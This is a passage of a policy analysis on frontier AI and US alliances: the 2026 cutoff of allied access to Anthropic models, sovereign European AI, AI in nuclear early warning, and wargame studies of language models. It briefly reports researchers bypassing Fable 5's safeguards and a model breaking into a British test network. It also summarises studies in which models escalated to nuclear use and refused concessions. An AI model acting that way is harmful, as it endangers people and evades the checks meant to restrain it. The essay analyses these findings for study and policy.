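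Allies would share the consequences of a mistaken launch without having taken part in the decision. Russia might retaliate against the European bases that hold American nuclear bombs, even if the host countries had opposed the launch. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the American–South Korean consultative group exist partly to give allies a voice before a president acts. An automatic system would leave no time for consultation, so allies would have to agree on each response years in advance. Estonia might accept that in return for a nearly certain promise of protection, but Germany or Italy would have less reason to, since they would face much of the danger on Estonia's behalf.

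## What happens to an alliance when one member controls the best AI?

AI could strain alliances even if no one automated nuclear weapons. Erik Lin-Greenberg, who ran the drone wargames, argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI could make it harder for allies to decide whether to fight and to fight together.

Fighting together is difficult when only some allies have the technology. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided bombs, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. AI could widen such gaps, and public opinion could add to them. One survey found that 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany both host large American forces, and their governments might forbid those forces from using such weapons on their territory.

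Sharing data is another obstacle. Software learns to recognise a missile site from many pictures of missile sites, and one ally may have better pictures than another. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence reports, which conceal how they obtained the information. AI needs the raw files, which may reveal what a country's satellites can see. If allies pool these files, an enemy could also mislead software across the alliance by planting false data in the least protected ally's network.

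Lin-Greenberg expected AI to give allies less time to decide together. If software spotted an enemy's missile launchers leaving their base, allies would have to agree on a response before the launchers dispersed. Some might not trust the software. In a 2018 survey, 13% of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks. During a crisis, an adversary could also make allies fear abandonment by releasing a forged video of a president questioning the alliance.

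Later events support the first half of this argument better than the second. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes how little data European forces can exchange. NATO's Link 16 network carries data only on targets that a radar or ship has already identified. Each system throws away faint echoes that might reveal an aircraft if combined. Ukraine's Delta system combines raw data from many sources, but it serves only one country's armed forces.

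Allies' policies on military AI have also diverged. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that Washington has backed away from a 2024 blueprint for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed, while European allies have generally been more restrained. It expects this divergence to make it harder to field systems that work together.

There is less evidence about speed because NATO has not yet had to make a collective decision at the pace Lin-Greenberg described. The mistrust of 2026 came from real American threats to annex Greenland, not from forgeries. Lin-Greenberg also expected allies to fall behind for lack of money, skill or public support, but in June 2026, rich allies that wanted the best American models could not use them because the American government had forbidden it.

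### Eighteen days in June

In early April the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. European governments also wanted access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

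On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to pass security checks first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of countries that includes France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but also Switzerland and India, which the United States has not promised to defend.

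A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with filters against dangerous hacking requests, went to the public. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

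The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Whichever side was right, allied governments had no part in the decision.

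G7 leaders met in France three days later. Some delegates asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). No European bank had yet received Mythos, although security experts feared that such models would make attacks on banks much worse. President Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that the models could be dangerous, but called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reports. He asked for direct cooperation between governments' security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

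On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An ally might reasonably wonder what that alignment would mean in a dispute with the United States.

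NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 July. Before the summit, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly, and a former NATO cyber official said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access to AI. The allies pledged to develop drones, a shared "warfighting cloud" and AI models that could all work together but, as ECFR points out, did not settle who would write the software or on what terms.

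### What allies asked for and what they got

Allies wanted dependable access but received separate permissions. When the controls ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). At the start of July, the European Union was still asking for Mythos, though it could use another specialised model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The "trusted partners" exemption was no longer urgent once the ban ended, but lifting the ban did not assure allies of access to the next model.

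The American government has since taken more control over releases. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and released it widely after officials agreed in July. In August the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly treat it as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the secrecy is a practical problem for allies regardless of the policy's merits. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

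Britain's access to American AI models shows how quickly the terms can change. The US administration had asked American developers not to give unreleased models to the British government's AI Security Institute, but it had reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra came from tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Britain therefore has closer access than an ordinary customer, but only because Washington currently permits it.

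### Is access becoming part of the guarantee?

There is a good case that the United States should give its allies access to its best AI. American agencies have tested Mythos for cyber defence and espionage, and in one government test it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. American troops in Europe depend on local ports, railways and power grids, so an ally that can't find the flaws in its own networks puts those troops at risk as well. The State Department has also said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", and allies urged to rely on a technology will expect to have it in a war.

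Washington also has reasons for caution. A model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers, and each additional user gives Russian or Chinese spies another chance to steal access. Lin-Greenberg notes that the United States withheld intelligence from South Vietnam because it feared communist sympathisers in the South Vietnamese forces. These risks are a good reason to check foreign users carefully, but a weaker justification for the June order, which treated a British security official and a Chinese one alike.

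For now, allies' access to the best AI looks more like a favour than part of the security guarantee. The United States has not publicly promised to keep any model running for an ally in wartime, and the AI companies' early lists of users did not match US defence commitments.

The distinction matters most in a war that the United States declines to join. Suppose that an ally fighting alone would have a 30% chance of defeat with an American command system, but an 80% chance if Washington cut the system off during the war. A weaker European system that no outsider could switch off would leave a 45% chance. If k is the probability that the American service keeps running, the American system is the better choice when

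k × 30% + (1 − k) × 80% < 45%

which is to say when k exceeds 70%. If the ally also trained its soldiers to manage without the system, so that a cut-off left a 55% chance of defeat, k would need to exceed only 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why preparing for a cut-off can make it safer to buy American.

The probability k differs from p, the chance that the guarantor intervenes. A president who refused to send troops might still supply software and intelligence, because this is cheap and puts few Americans in danger. The United States helped Ukraine in this way, but temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance in March 2025. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott 2026) reports that it halted intelligence cooperation again in October 2026, including early warnings of ballistic missiles. Ukraine has no American defence guarantee, so its experience is an imperfect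 guide for NATO members, but it does show that Washington will withdraw digital help from a friendly country in the middle of a war.

No published study appears to have measured whether the June episode changed anyone's estimate of p. Allied leaders complained about access to technology, but a government can be angry about that and still expect American forces to defend it. New spending on European AI doesn't prove that estimates of p fell, since governments also want the jobs and tax revenue. The Greenland dispute and the war with Iran were also damaging trust at the time. A researcher could separate the causes with a survey experiment that tells some Estonian or South Korean officials about a cut-off and others about uninterrupted access, then asks both groups whether the United States would fight. The effect on adversaries is even less certain. Russian leaders may have seen the ban as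 evidence of a divided alliance, or only of Washington guarding its best technology.

### Lessons from nuclear sharing

Under nuclear sharing, NATO allies already train to use American weapons that only the US president can release.

| | Nuclear sharing | Frontier model run by its developer | American software in an ally's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ally holds | Aircraft and trained crews | An account | The weapon, often without the source code |
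| Who can prevent its use | The US president | The US government or the company | The US government, through export rules |
| How quickly | At once, by refusing release; flying the bombs home takes longer | Within hours | At once, where a mission needs American approval |

Washington can veto allies' use of both shared nuclear weapons and American AI, but doubt about whether it would allow their use does much less harm to nuclear sharing. A bomb in a Belgian vault can deter Russia even if the president would probably never release it, because even a small chance of nuclear war may be enough to deter an attack, while an air-defence system with a small chance of working is nearly useless. Allies also use AI every day, so losing it would disrupt their forces at once, but they might never need the bomb.

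Allies have no equivalent of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group for frontier models. In June, a commerce secretary's letter to a private company was enough to cut off their access. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

When a private company owns the best AI, the company as well as Washington may be able to veto an ally's use of it. Anthropic has refused to let the American military use its models for "all lawful purposes", including fully automated killing, and has been fighting the Pentagon in court over that refusal. A company could likewise refuse an ally a military use that Washington supported, whereas the manufacturer of a nuclear bomb has no say in when a president uses it. A dispute between the company and the American government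 could also hurt an ally. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would be awkward for any allied force that had built its plans around Anthropic's models.

Companies can promise to resist government orders to cut off foreign customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Microsoft has told Europeans it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. A lawsuit might protect a hospital or a bank in peacetime, but in a war an ally could lose territory before the court ruled.

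### Buying American, or paying for access in other ways

The simplest choice for most allies is to keep buying American systems. These are usually the most capable, and forces that share software can fight together more easily. But buying them makes allies dependent on the United States, and this can be true even when the software is supposed to be open. The US Air Force manages the Government Reference Architecture, which lets drones from different manufacturers work together. Developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of its code. An ally that adopted it could not fully check what the software did or adapt it freely.

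American control can extend to European weapons. When Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles, known in France as SCALP, Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data were subject to American export rules, so Washington had to approve their use. A European government planning to defend Estonia would want to know before a war whether its own missiles had the same limitation.

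American companies have reason to want more predictable rules. The administration's own strategy aims to spread American AI abroad, and Brookings (2026) argues that the June order undermined it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, made a similar complaint in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Lost sales give allies some influence, but probably not enough to outweigh a president's fear of a security breach.

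Allies can also offer electricity, land for data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain in return for access. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, even as Washington was restricting their access to the best American models. An ally that offers computing capacity (the specialised chips that train and run models) needs a written commitment in exchange, because hosting the machines does not give it control over the software. The June order restricted access by nationality, so a German officer would have lost access even to a copy of Fable 5 running in Frankfurt. An ally could threaten to shut down an American company's data centre in response, but a shutdown would hurt the company only if it had little spare capacity elsewhere.

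AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is a closer form of cooperation. It is best known for a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers advanced technologies including AI. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries flew drones together, exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. They have also worked on shared software to analyse sonar data from their patrol aircraft. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two from licensing.

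This partly answers Lin-Greenberg's call for formal agreements on sharing data. Each partner contributes something, so each has a reason to continue the arrangement. But small trials of military software do not guarantee access to the strongest commercial models. The order of 12 June covered Australians and Britons along with everyone else, despite AUKUS.

### Building without Washington

Several governments are paying for alternatives. The French armed forces have an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral, and the European Defence Fund is supporting a language model that states could run privately, according to Euronews (2026). France is also testing Arcadia, a battlefield command system that French companies built along the lines of the American system Maven (Defence Online). A group of British firms including BAE Systems plans to build what it calls Britain's first fully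 sovereign frontier model.

The EU is using its defence loans for the same purpose. Oxford Analytica notes that products governments buy under the EU's SAFE loan scheme must contain at least 65% European components. For AI, contractors must also show that they can modify their products without restrictions from outside the EU. This rule directly addresses the Storm Shadow problem, but it may also exclude the best available product.

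ECFR would prefer a NATO-wide system, with source code that every member could inspect and an independent multinational body to certify and distribute it. If the United States refused, the EU would build one with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. ECFR concedes this would be expensive. It would also have to satisfy many governments, and European militaries already struggle to connect the systems they have.

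A home-built model can be useful even if it is weaker than the best American models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that much weaker models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. A ministry that wants to check its software for ordinary mistakes may need only a model it can run on its own computers. The gap matters more against an attacker with the strongest models, which may find flaws that the weaker model misses.

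Some countries will turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no government can switch off remotely. Many of the best are Chinese. RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A NATO army would be wary of putting a Chinese model into its command systems, since hidden behaviour can be hard to detect. For less sensitive work, the choice between a Chinese model and an American service that might become unavailable is closer than it was before June.

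Most allies seem likely to combine these approaches. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments' thinking was to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible. Armed forces would have to buy and maintain two systems and train people on both, because a backup that no one practises with would do little to reduce the damage from a cut-off.

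In a November paper on a more European NATO, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the alliance's European members must be able to use military AI without the United States, including advanced models that coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. Europeans had assumed that American AI-enabled weapons would continue to follow principles the allies had agreed on, but ICDS argues that the United States has since cast aside many of the concerns behind them to compete with China. Using military AI independently would require a complete European AI industry and faster adoption by Europe's armies, which currently vary widely in their use of AI.

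Elbridge Colby's plan for NATO strengthens this conclusion, because American control of the command software would give Washington a veto over a conventional war that Europeans were supposed to lead. But a European AI industry will take years to build, and American troops may leave sooner. Until that industry exists, the most useful protections may be modest ones: written terms for wartime service, copies of essential software on allied computers, and regular exercises with the American systems switched off.

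## Would AI make a crisis over an ally harder to control?

An ally that keeps its American software throughout a crisis must still decide whether to trust it. If Russia massed troops near Estonia and a satellite detected the heat of several missile launches, leaders in Washington and Europe would have minutes to work out whether the launches were a test, a conventional strike on an Estonian airfield or the start of a nuclear attack. Such a crisis gets out of control when leaders misread what has happened or run out of time to think about it. AI could ease or worsen both problems, depending on where governments use it.

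### From sensor to decision

A warning goes through roughly five stages before a leader acts on it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help with the first three.

1. Detection: satellites and radars register a possible launch. American systems already do part of this automatically. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.
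2. Fusion: officers combine readings from different sensors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would search satellite, radar and other intelligence data together for connections that people might miss.
3. Assessment: officers judge whether the launch is real and what it means. Software could compare its heat with that of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor.
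4. Options: the leader's staff prepare possible responses. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could draft these and predict an adversary's reaction. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, urges the Pentagon to use them to understand how a conflict might escalate.
5. Communication: leaders talk to allies and to the adversary, and send orders to their forces. The Pentagon has been working AI into the cyber defences of its nuclear networks, according to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

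Few of these uses are yet part of nuclear command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems. But Shanahan, a retired American general who led some of the Pentagon's early AI work, thinks AI will almost certainly influence them indirectly. For example, a language model might summarise reports for a conventional war plan, and a nuclear planner might later rely on the summary without knowing that a model wrote it.

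Scharre and Depp likewise say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning and intelligence analysis, as it did in the war with Iran. This offers an ally limited reassurance, because a war over Estonia would probably begin with conventional weapons, and AI that analyses intelligence and drafts plans could influence the president's choices long before anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

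### More time to think, or less

A land-based missile would take roughly 30 minutes to arrive. If officers needed 8 minutes to confirm the launch and carrying out an order took another 10, the president would have 12 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in 3 minutes would raise that to 17. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that extra minutes would allow more deliberate thought and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning.

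AI could also give leaders less time to decide by speeding up conventional war, as fast machines did in the RAND wargame. Horowitz notes that a government afraid of losing within hours might plan to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or let junior commanders fire them. Defending an ally could create this pressure. If NATO's software chose targets quickly enough to stop an invasion of Estonia, Russian commanders would have less time to tell whether strikes on their radars were meant to save Estonia or to blind Russia's nuclear forces.

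People under pressure may also rely too heavily on machines. In automation bias, people trust a machine so much that they hand over judgements they are better placed to make. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and perfectly reliable instruments contradicted it.

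In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack of five missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and he correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Software that only compares heat signatures would not account for the small number of missiles. Oko did not use machine learning, but the case shows the kind of judgement that automation bias could discourage.

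Petrov's doubt also made statistical sense, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that over 10,000 days of crisis a warning system detects one real attack and gives ten false alarms. Any one alarm then has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. If AI removed nine of the ten false alarms, that chance would rise to 1 in 2, and officers would be right to take alarms more seriously. But they might also stop checking them. If they went from believing 1% of false alarms to believing 20%, the expected number of false alarms reported as real attacks would double, from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the system gave far fewer false alarms.

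Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new. After some failures, people may trust it too little and ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. With experience, they eventually learn how much to trust it. That will be difficult with nuclear warning software, because officers can't learn how well it handles real attacks.

Horowitz adds that countries confident in their second strike should have less reason to take risks with AI. The United States can wait out a doubtful warning of an attack on itself, since its submarines would survive. It has less time when the warning concerns an ally, because an invasion may succeed before the facts are clear.

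### The case for a calmer crisis

Most published writing on AI and nuclear weapons is negative, according to Lin's search for work since 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). The more hopeful argument is that crises are dangerous partly because leaders know too little. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understood the risks better. Scharre and Depp (2024) made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published by War on the Rocks, but warned that misuse could be catastrophic. A president who learns early that an invasion force is gathering can send reinforcements or negotiate before fighting begins. Clearer options could also help if they gave the president a middle course between abandoning the ally and launching a major attack.

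CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an early 2023 experiment on a crisis over an ally. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green, a nuclear power. Green's treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

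Purple followed the same script in both groups. After an initial crisis, it struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing Orange troops and four Green military advisers. It then attacked both countries, hitting Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the initial crisis or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the final round, though, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a stronger conventional response. They hoped that greater force would end the war sooner and make up for what they didn't know. Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its leaders getting advice from software that had outdated information.

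The CSIS experiment does not establish its conclusion that AI is as likely to steady a crisis as to destabilise it. Purple had AI in both groups, so the experiment had no crisis without AI for comparison, and AI did not advise any of the players. With only 29 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in nuclear risk. Its clearest lesson is that ignorance of an adversary's AI can make a war over an ally more violent. The ally might welcome a stronger response as proof of commitment, but much of the fighting would be on its territory. By the final round, Orange had lost half of its critical civilian infrastructure, including water and energy.

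### Language models as leaders

If staff use language models to draft options, a model's tendencies could influence what a president sees. Researchers have mostly studied those tendencies by having models make a leader's decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave three OpenAI models the same crisis as a group of human experts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other in nuclear crises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with students. The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

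| Study | Models | Scenarios and runs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | One US–China crisis near Taiwan; 80 simulated games per configuration | Choices among 21 actions, compared with those of 214 experts |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Seven nuclear crises; 21 games, 329 turns | Escalation on a 30-option scale, and who won |
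| Solopova and colleagues | Six, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four simulations, including one on Taiwan | Agreement with students; severity of actions |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation; about 380,000 answers | Share of escalation answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use |

In the 2024 study, the experts and models advised a president whose aircraft carrier group faced Chinese militia boats. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The two newer models were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets, though all three models also favored holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant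 difference, which suggests that such models may not predict a particular leader's decisions well.

Payne's games were far more violent. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one.

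GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, because it escalated much further as defeat approached. A guarantor trying to save an ally before its capital falls would also face a deadline.

One of Payne's scenarios directly tests an alliance commitment. Payne told each model in the prompt that three allies were watching a territorial dispute and would reconsider their security ties if it backed down. The games ended very differently from one another.

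| Players | Most extreme action by either side | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear strike on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, one slowly lost territory while trying to "preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight on the opponent's terms". The same promise to allies led to nuclear strikes in one game and a long, restrained contest in another. Three games are too few to show which outcome is more typical. The allies were only a line in the prompt, so they could not ask for restraint, offer troops or refuse to let the guarantor use their bases. The prompt also stated as fact that the guarantor would lose its allies if it backed down, which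 real leaders would have to judge for themselves.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. Its models could choose no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. The share of answers choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, also Chinese, but no model chose actual nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers. Payne's longer games explain part of the gap. They averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be

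1 − 0.98^31 = 47%.

That is still only half of the 95% in Payne's games, so other features of those games must have mattered too.

Solopova and colleagues found that models chose harsher actions as the simulations went on, though they explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and lower risk. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

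### How much the games can show

Most of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour depended heavily on the test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether to attack an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that their leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 chose to launch in at least 93% of runs in every version, compared with less than 2% of its answers in the benchmark.

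Payne's scoring also encouraged violence. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. The models could not see the points for each action, but they could see who was gaining territory. Their refusal to make concessions may therefore reflect the game's rules as much as any tendency they would still show when briefing a president.

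None of these studies tested a leader who receives advice from a model. A president's staff could question the advice or ignore it, but automation bias might lead them to accept it. They might also fail to notice how unstable the advice was. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked only once would see a single confident recommendation. Asking repeatedly would reveal the inconsistency, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

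The results also become outdated quickly. By December 2026 OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the British test network, and newer models may be more or less aggressive than their predecessors.

### When allies see different pictures

A president can decide alone, but NATO acts by consensus. Suppose that each of its 32 members had its own warning system, with a 98% chance of recognising a real attack. If the systems' errors were independent, the chance that all 32 recognised it would be

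0.98^32 = 52%.

In practice, many members rely on a few countries' sensors, governments can talk to each other, and the United States would not have to wait for everyone. Still, Russia might need to deceive only the worst-equipped member to delay a collective response. Shanahan warns that adversaries could produce false information to distort the signs of an attack.

Using different systems also has an advantage, because the alliance would act on a false alarm only if every system got it wrong. If all members used the same American software, they would agree sooner but share its mistakes. They could keep some independence by pooling raw data and assessing it separately, but raw data is what allies are most reluctant to share.

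Allies might get different advice even if they use the same language model. If it recommended a threat 80% of the time and an attack the other 20%, two governments asking the same question would get different answers 32% of the time. The advice also varies with the country being advised. Jensen and colleagues found that models, on average, chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States and more often when advising Britain or France. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines, but it could still divide NATO's three nuclear powers.

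Language can have a larger effect. In Touchent's scenario with two evenly matched sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In another scenario, telling the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt also sharply reduced launches. Five of the nine models did not launch less often in Japanese, mostly because they launched almost every time in any language. The scenario was artificial, and Japan has no nuclear weapons. But American and Japanese officials discussing how to respond to China could receive opposite advice from the same model without knowing why.

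### Looking for failures before a crisis

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants governments to look for such weaknesses in advance. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent the accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

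Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that people make the important judgements. NTI argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It considers a "human in the loop" insufficient if that person relies on AI-written assessments, or if events move too fast to follow without AI. NTI also points out that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officers don't understand the models.

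Shanahan's recommendations suggest that a review should trace how AI in conventional weapons, intelligence and planning could affect a nuclear decision, and that testers should deliberately try to make those systems fail. Shanahan also wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would help keep unlabelled AI-written summaries from reaching nuclear planners.

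Periodic reviews may not keep up with software that developers replace every few months. Governments would have to repeat the main tests, including tests of how officers respond when the software is wrong, after each major update. Allies would also have trouble judging the results, because a government is unlikely to publish the weaknesses of its nuclear systems. The United States could brief allies through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but an ally such as Estonia would still largely have to trust what it was told.

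Joint exercises would give allies more direct experience of using AI in a crisis. CSIS recommends expanding the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Exercises to cover crises that involve a coalition. In these exercises, military commands practise working over a shared network with AI. Organisers could give ministers conflicting machine assessments of the same missile launch and see how long the ministers take to agree on what happened.

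## Is there an AI arms race, and would it make war more likely?

Governments could avoid some of these failures by testing military AI for longer before using it, but each has reason to fear what its rivals will field in the meantime. That fear can drive an arms race, in which rivals enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. Two countries that buy tanks to fight different neighbours are not in an arms race, because neither is responding to the other.

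Arms races often grow out of a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. If the United States buys drones to defend Taiwan, Chinese planners have to consider that those drones could also attack Chinese ports, and they may build more of their own even if neither government wants a war. A race can also begin because one side intends to attack. Restraint may ease a security dilemma, but it may also encourage a state that wants territory. China openly claims Taiwan, so its rivalry with the United States involves both a security dilemma and a territorial ambition.

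People use "AI arms race" to describe competition in military AI, competition in general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, and sometimes nuclear build-ups that AI may encourage, though the term fits some of these better than others.

### Drones and military software

SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending and arsenals, gives these estimates for the three powers. The American warhead figure is the combined American and Russian total minus Russia's.

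| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | $190 billion |
| Real change from 2024 | −7.5% | +7.4% | +5.9% |
| Usable nuclear warheads, January 2026 | about 3,700 | about 620 | about 4,400 |

Plans for drone spending look much more like an arms race than total military spending does, since the American total fell in 2025 as Washington scaled back military aid. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that this office has essentially absorbed Replicator, the programme that delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the largest one-year rise for any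 defence programme or office. Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, so it is better evidence of the Pentagon's ambition than of future drone deliveries.

China has a far larger drone industry than the United States. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, a figure that appears to include civilian models, while the Pentagon's target was 300,000 military drones by 2027. Ferguson also says China has the world's best software for controlling swarms. Russia mass-produces drones too, but Ferguson considers it badly behind in everything required for AI, including chips, data centres and advanced models.

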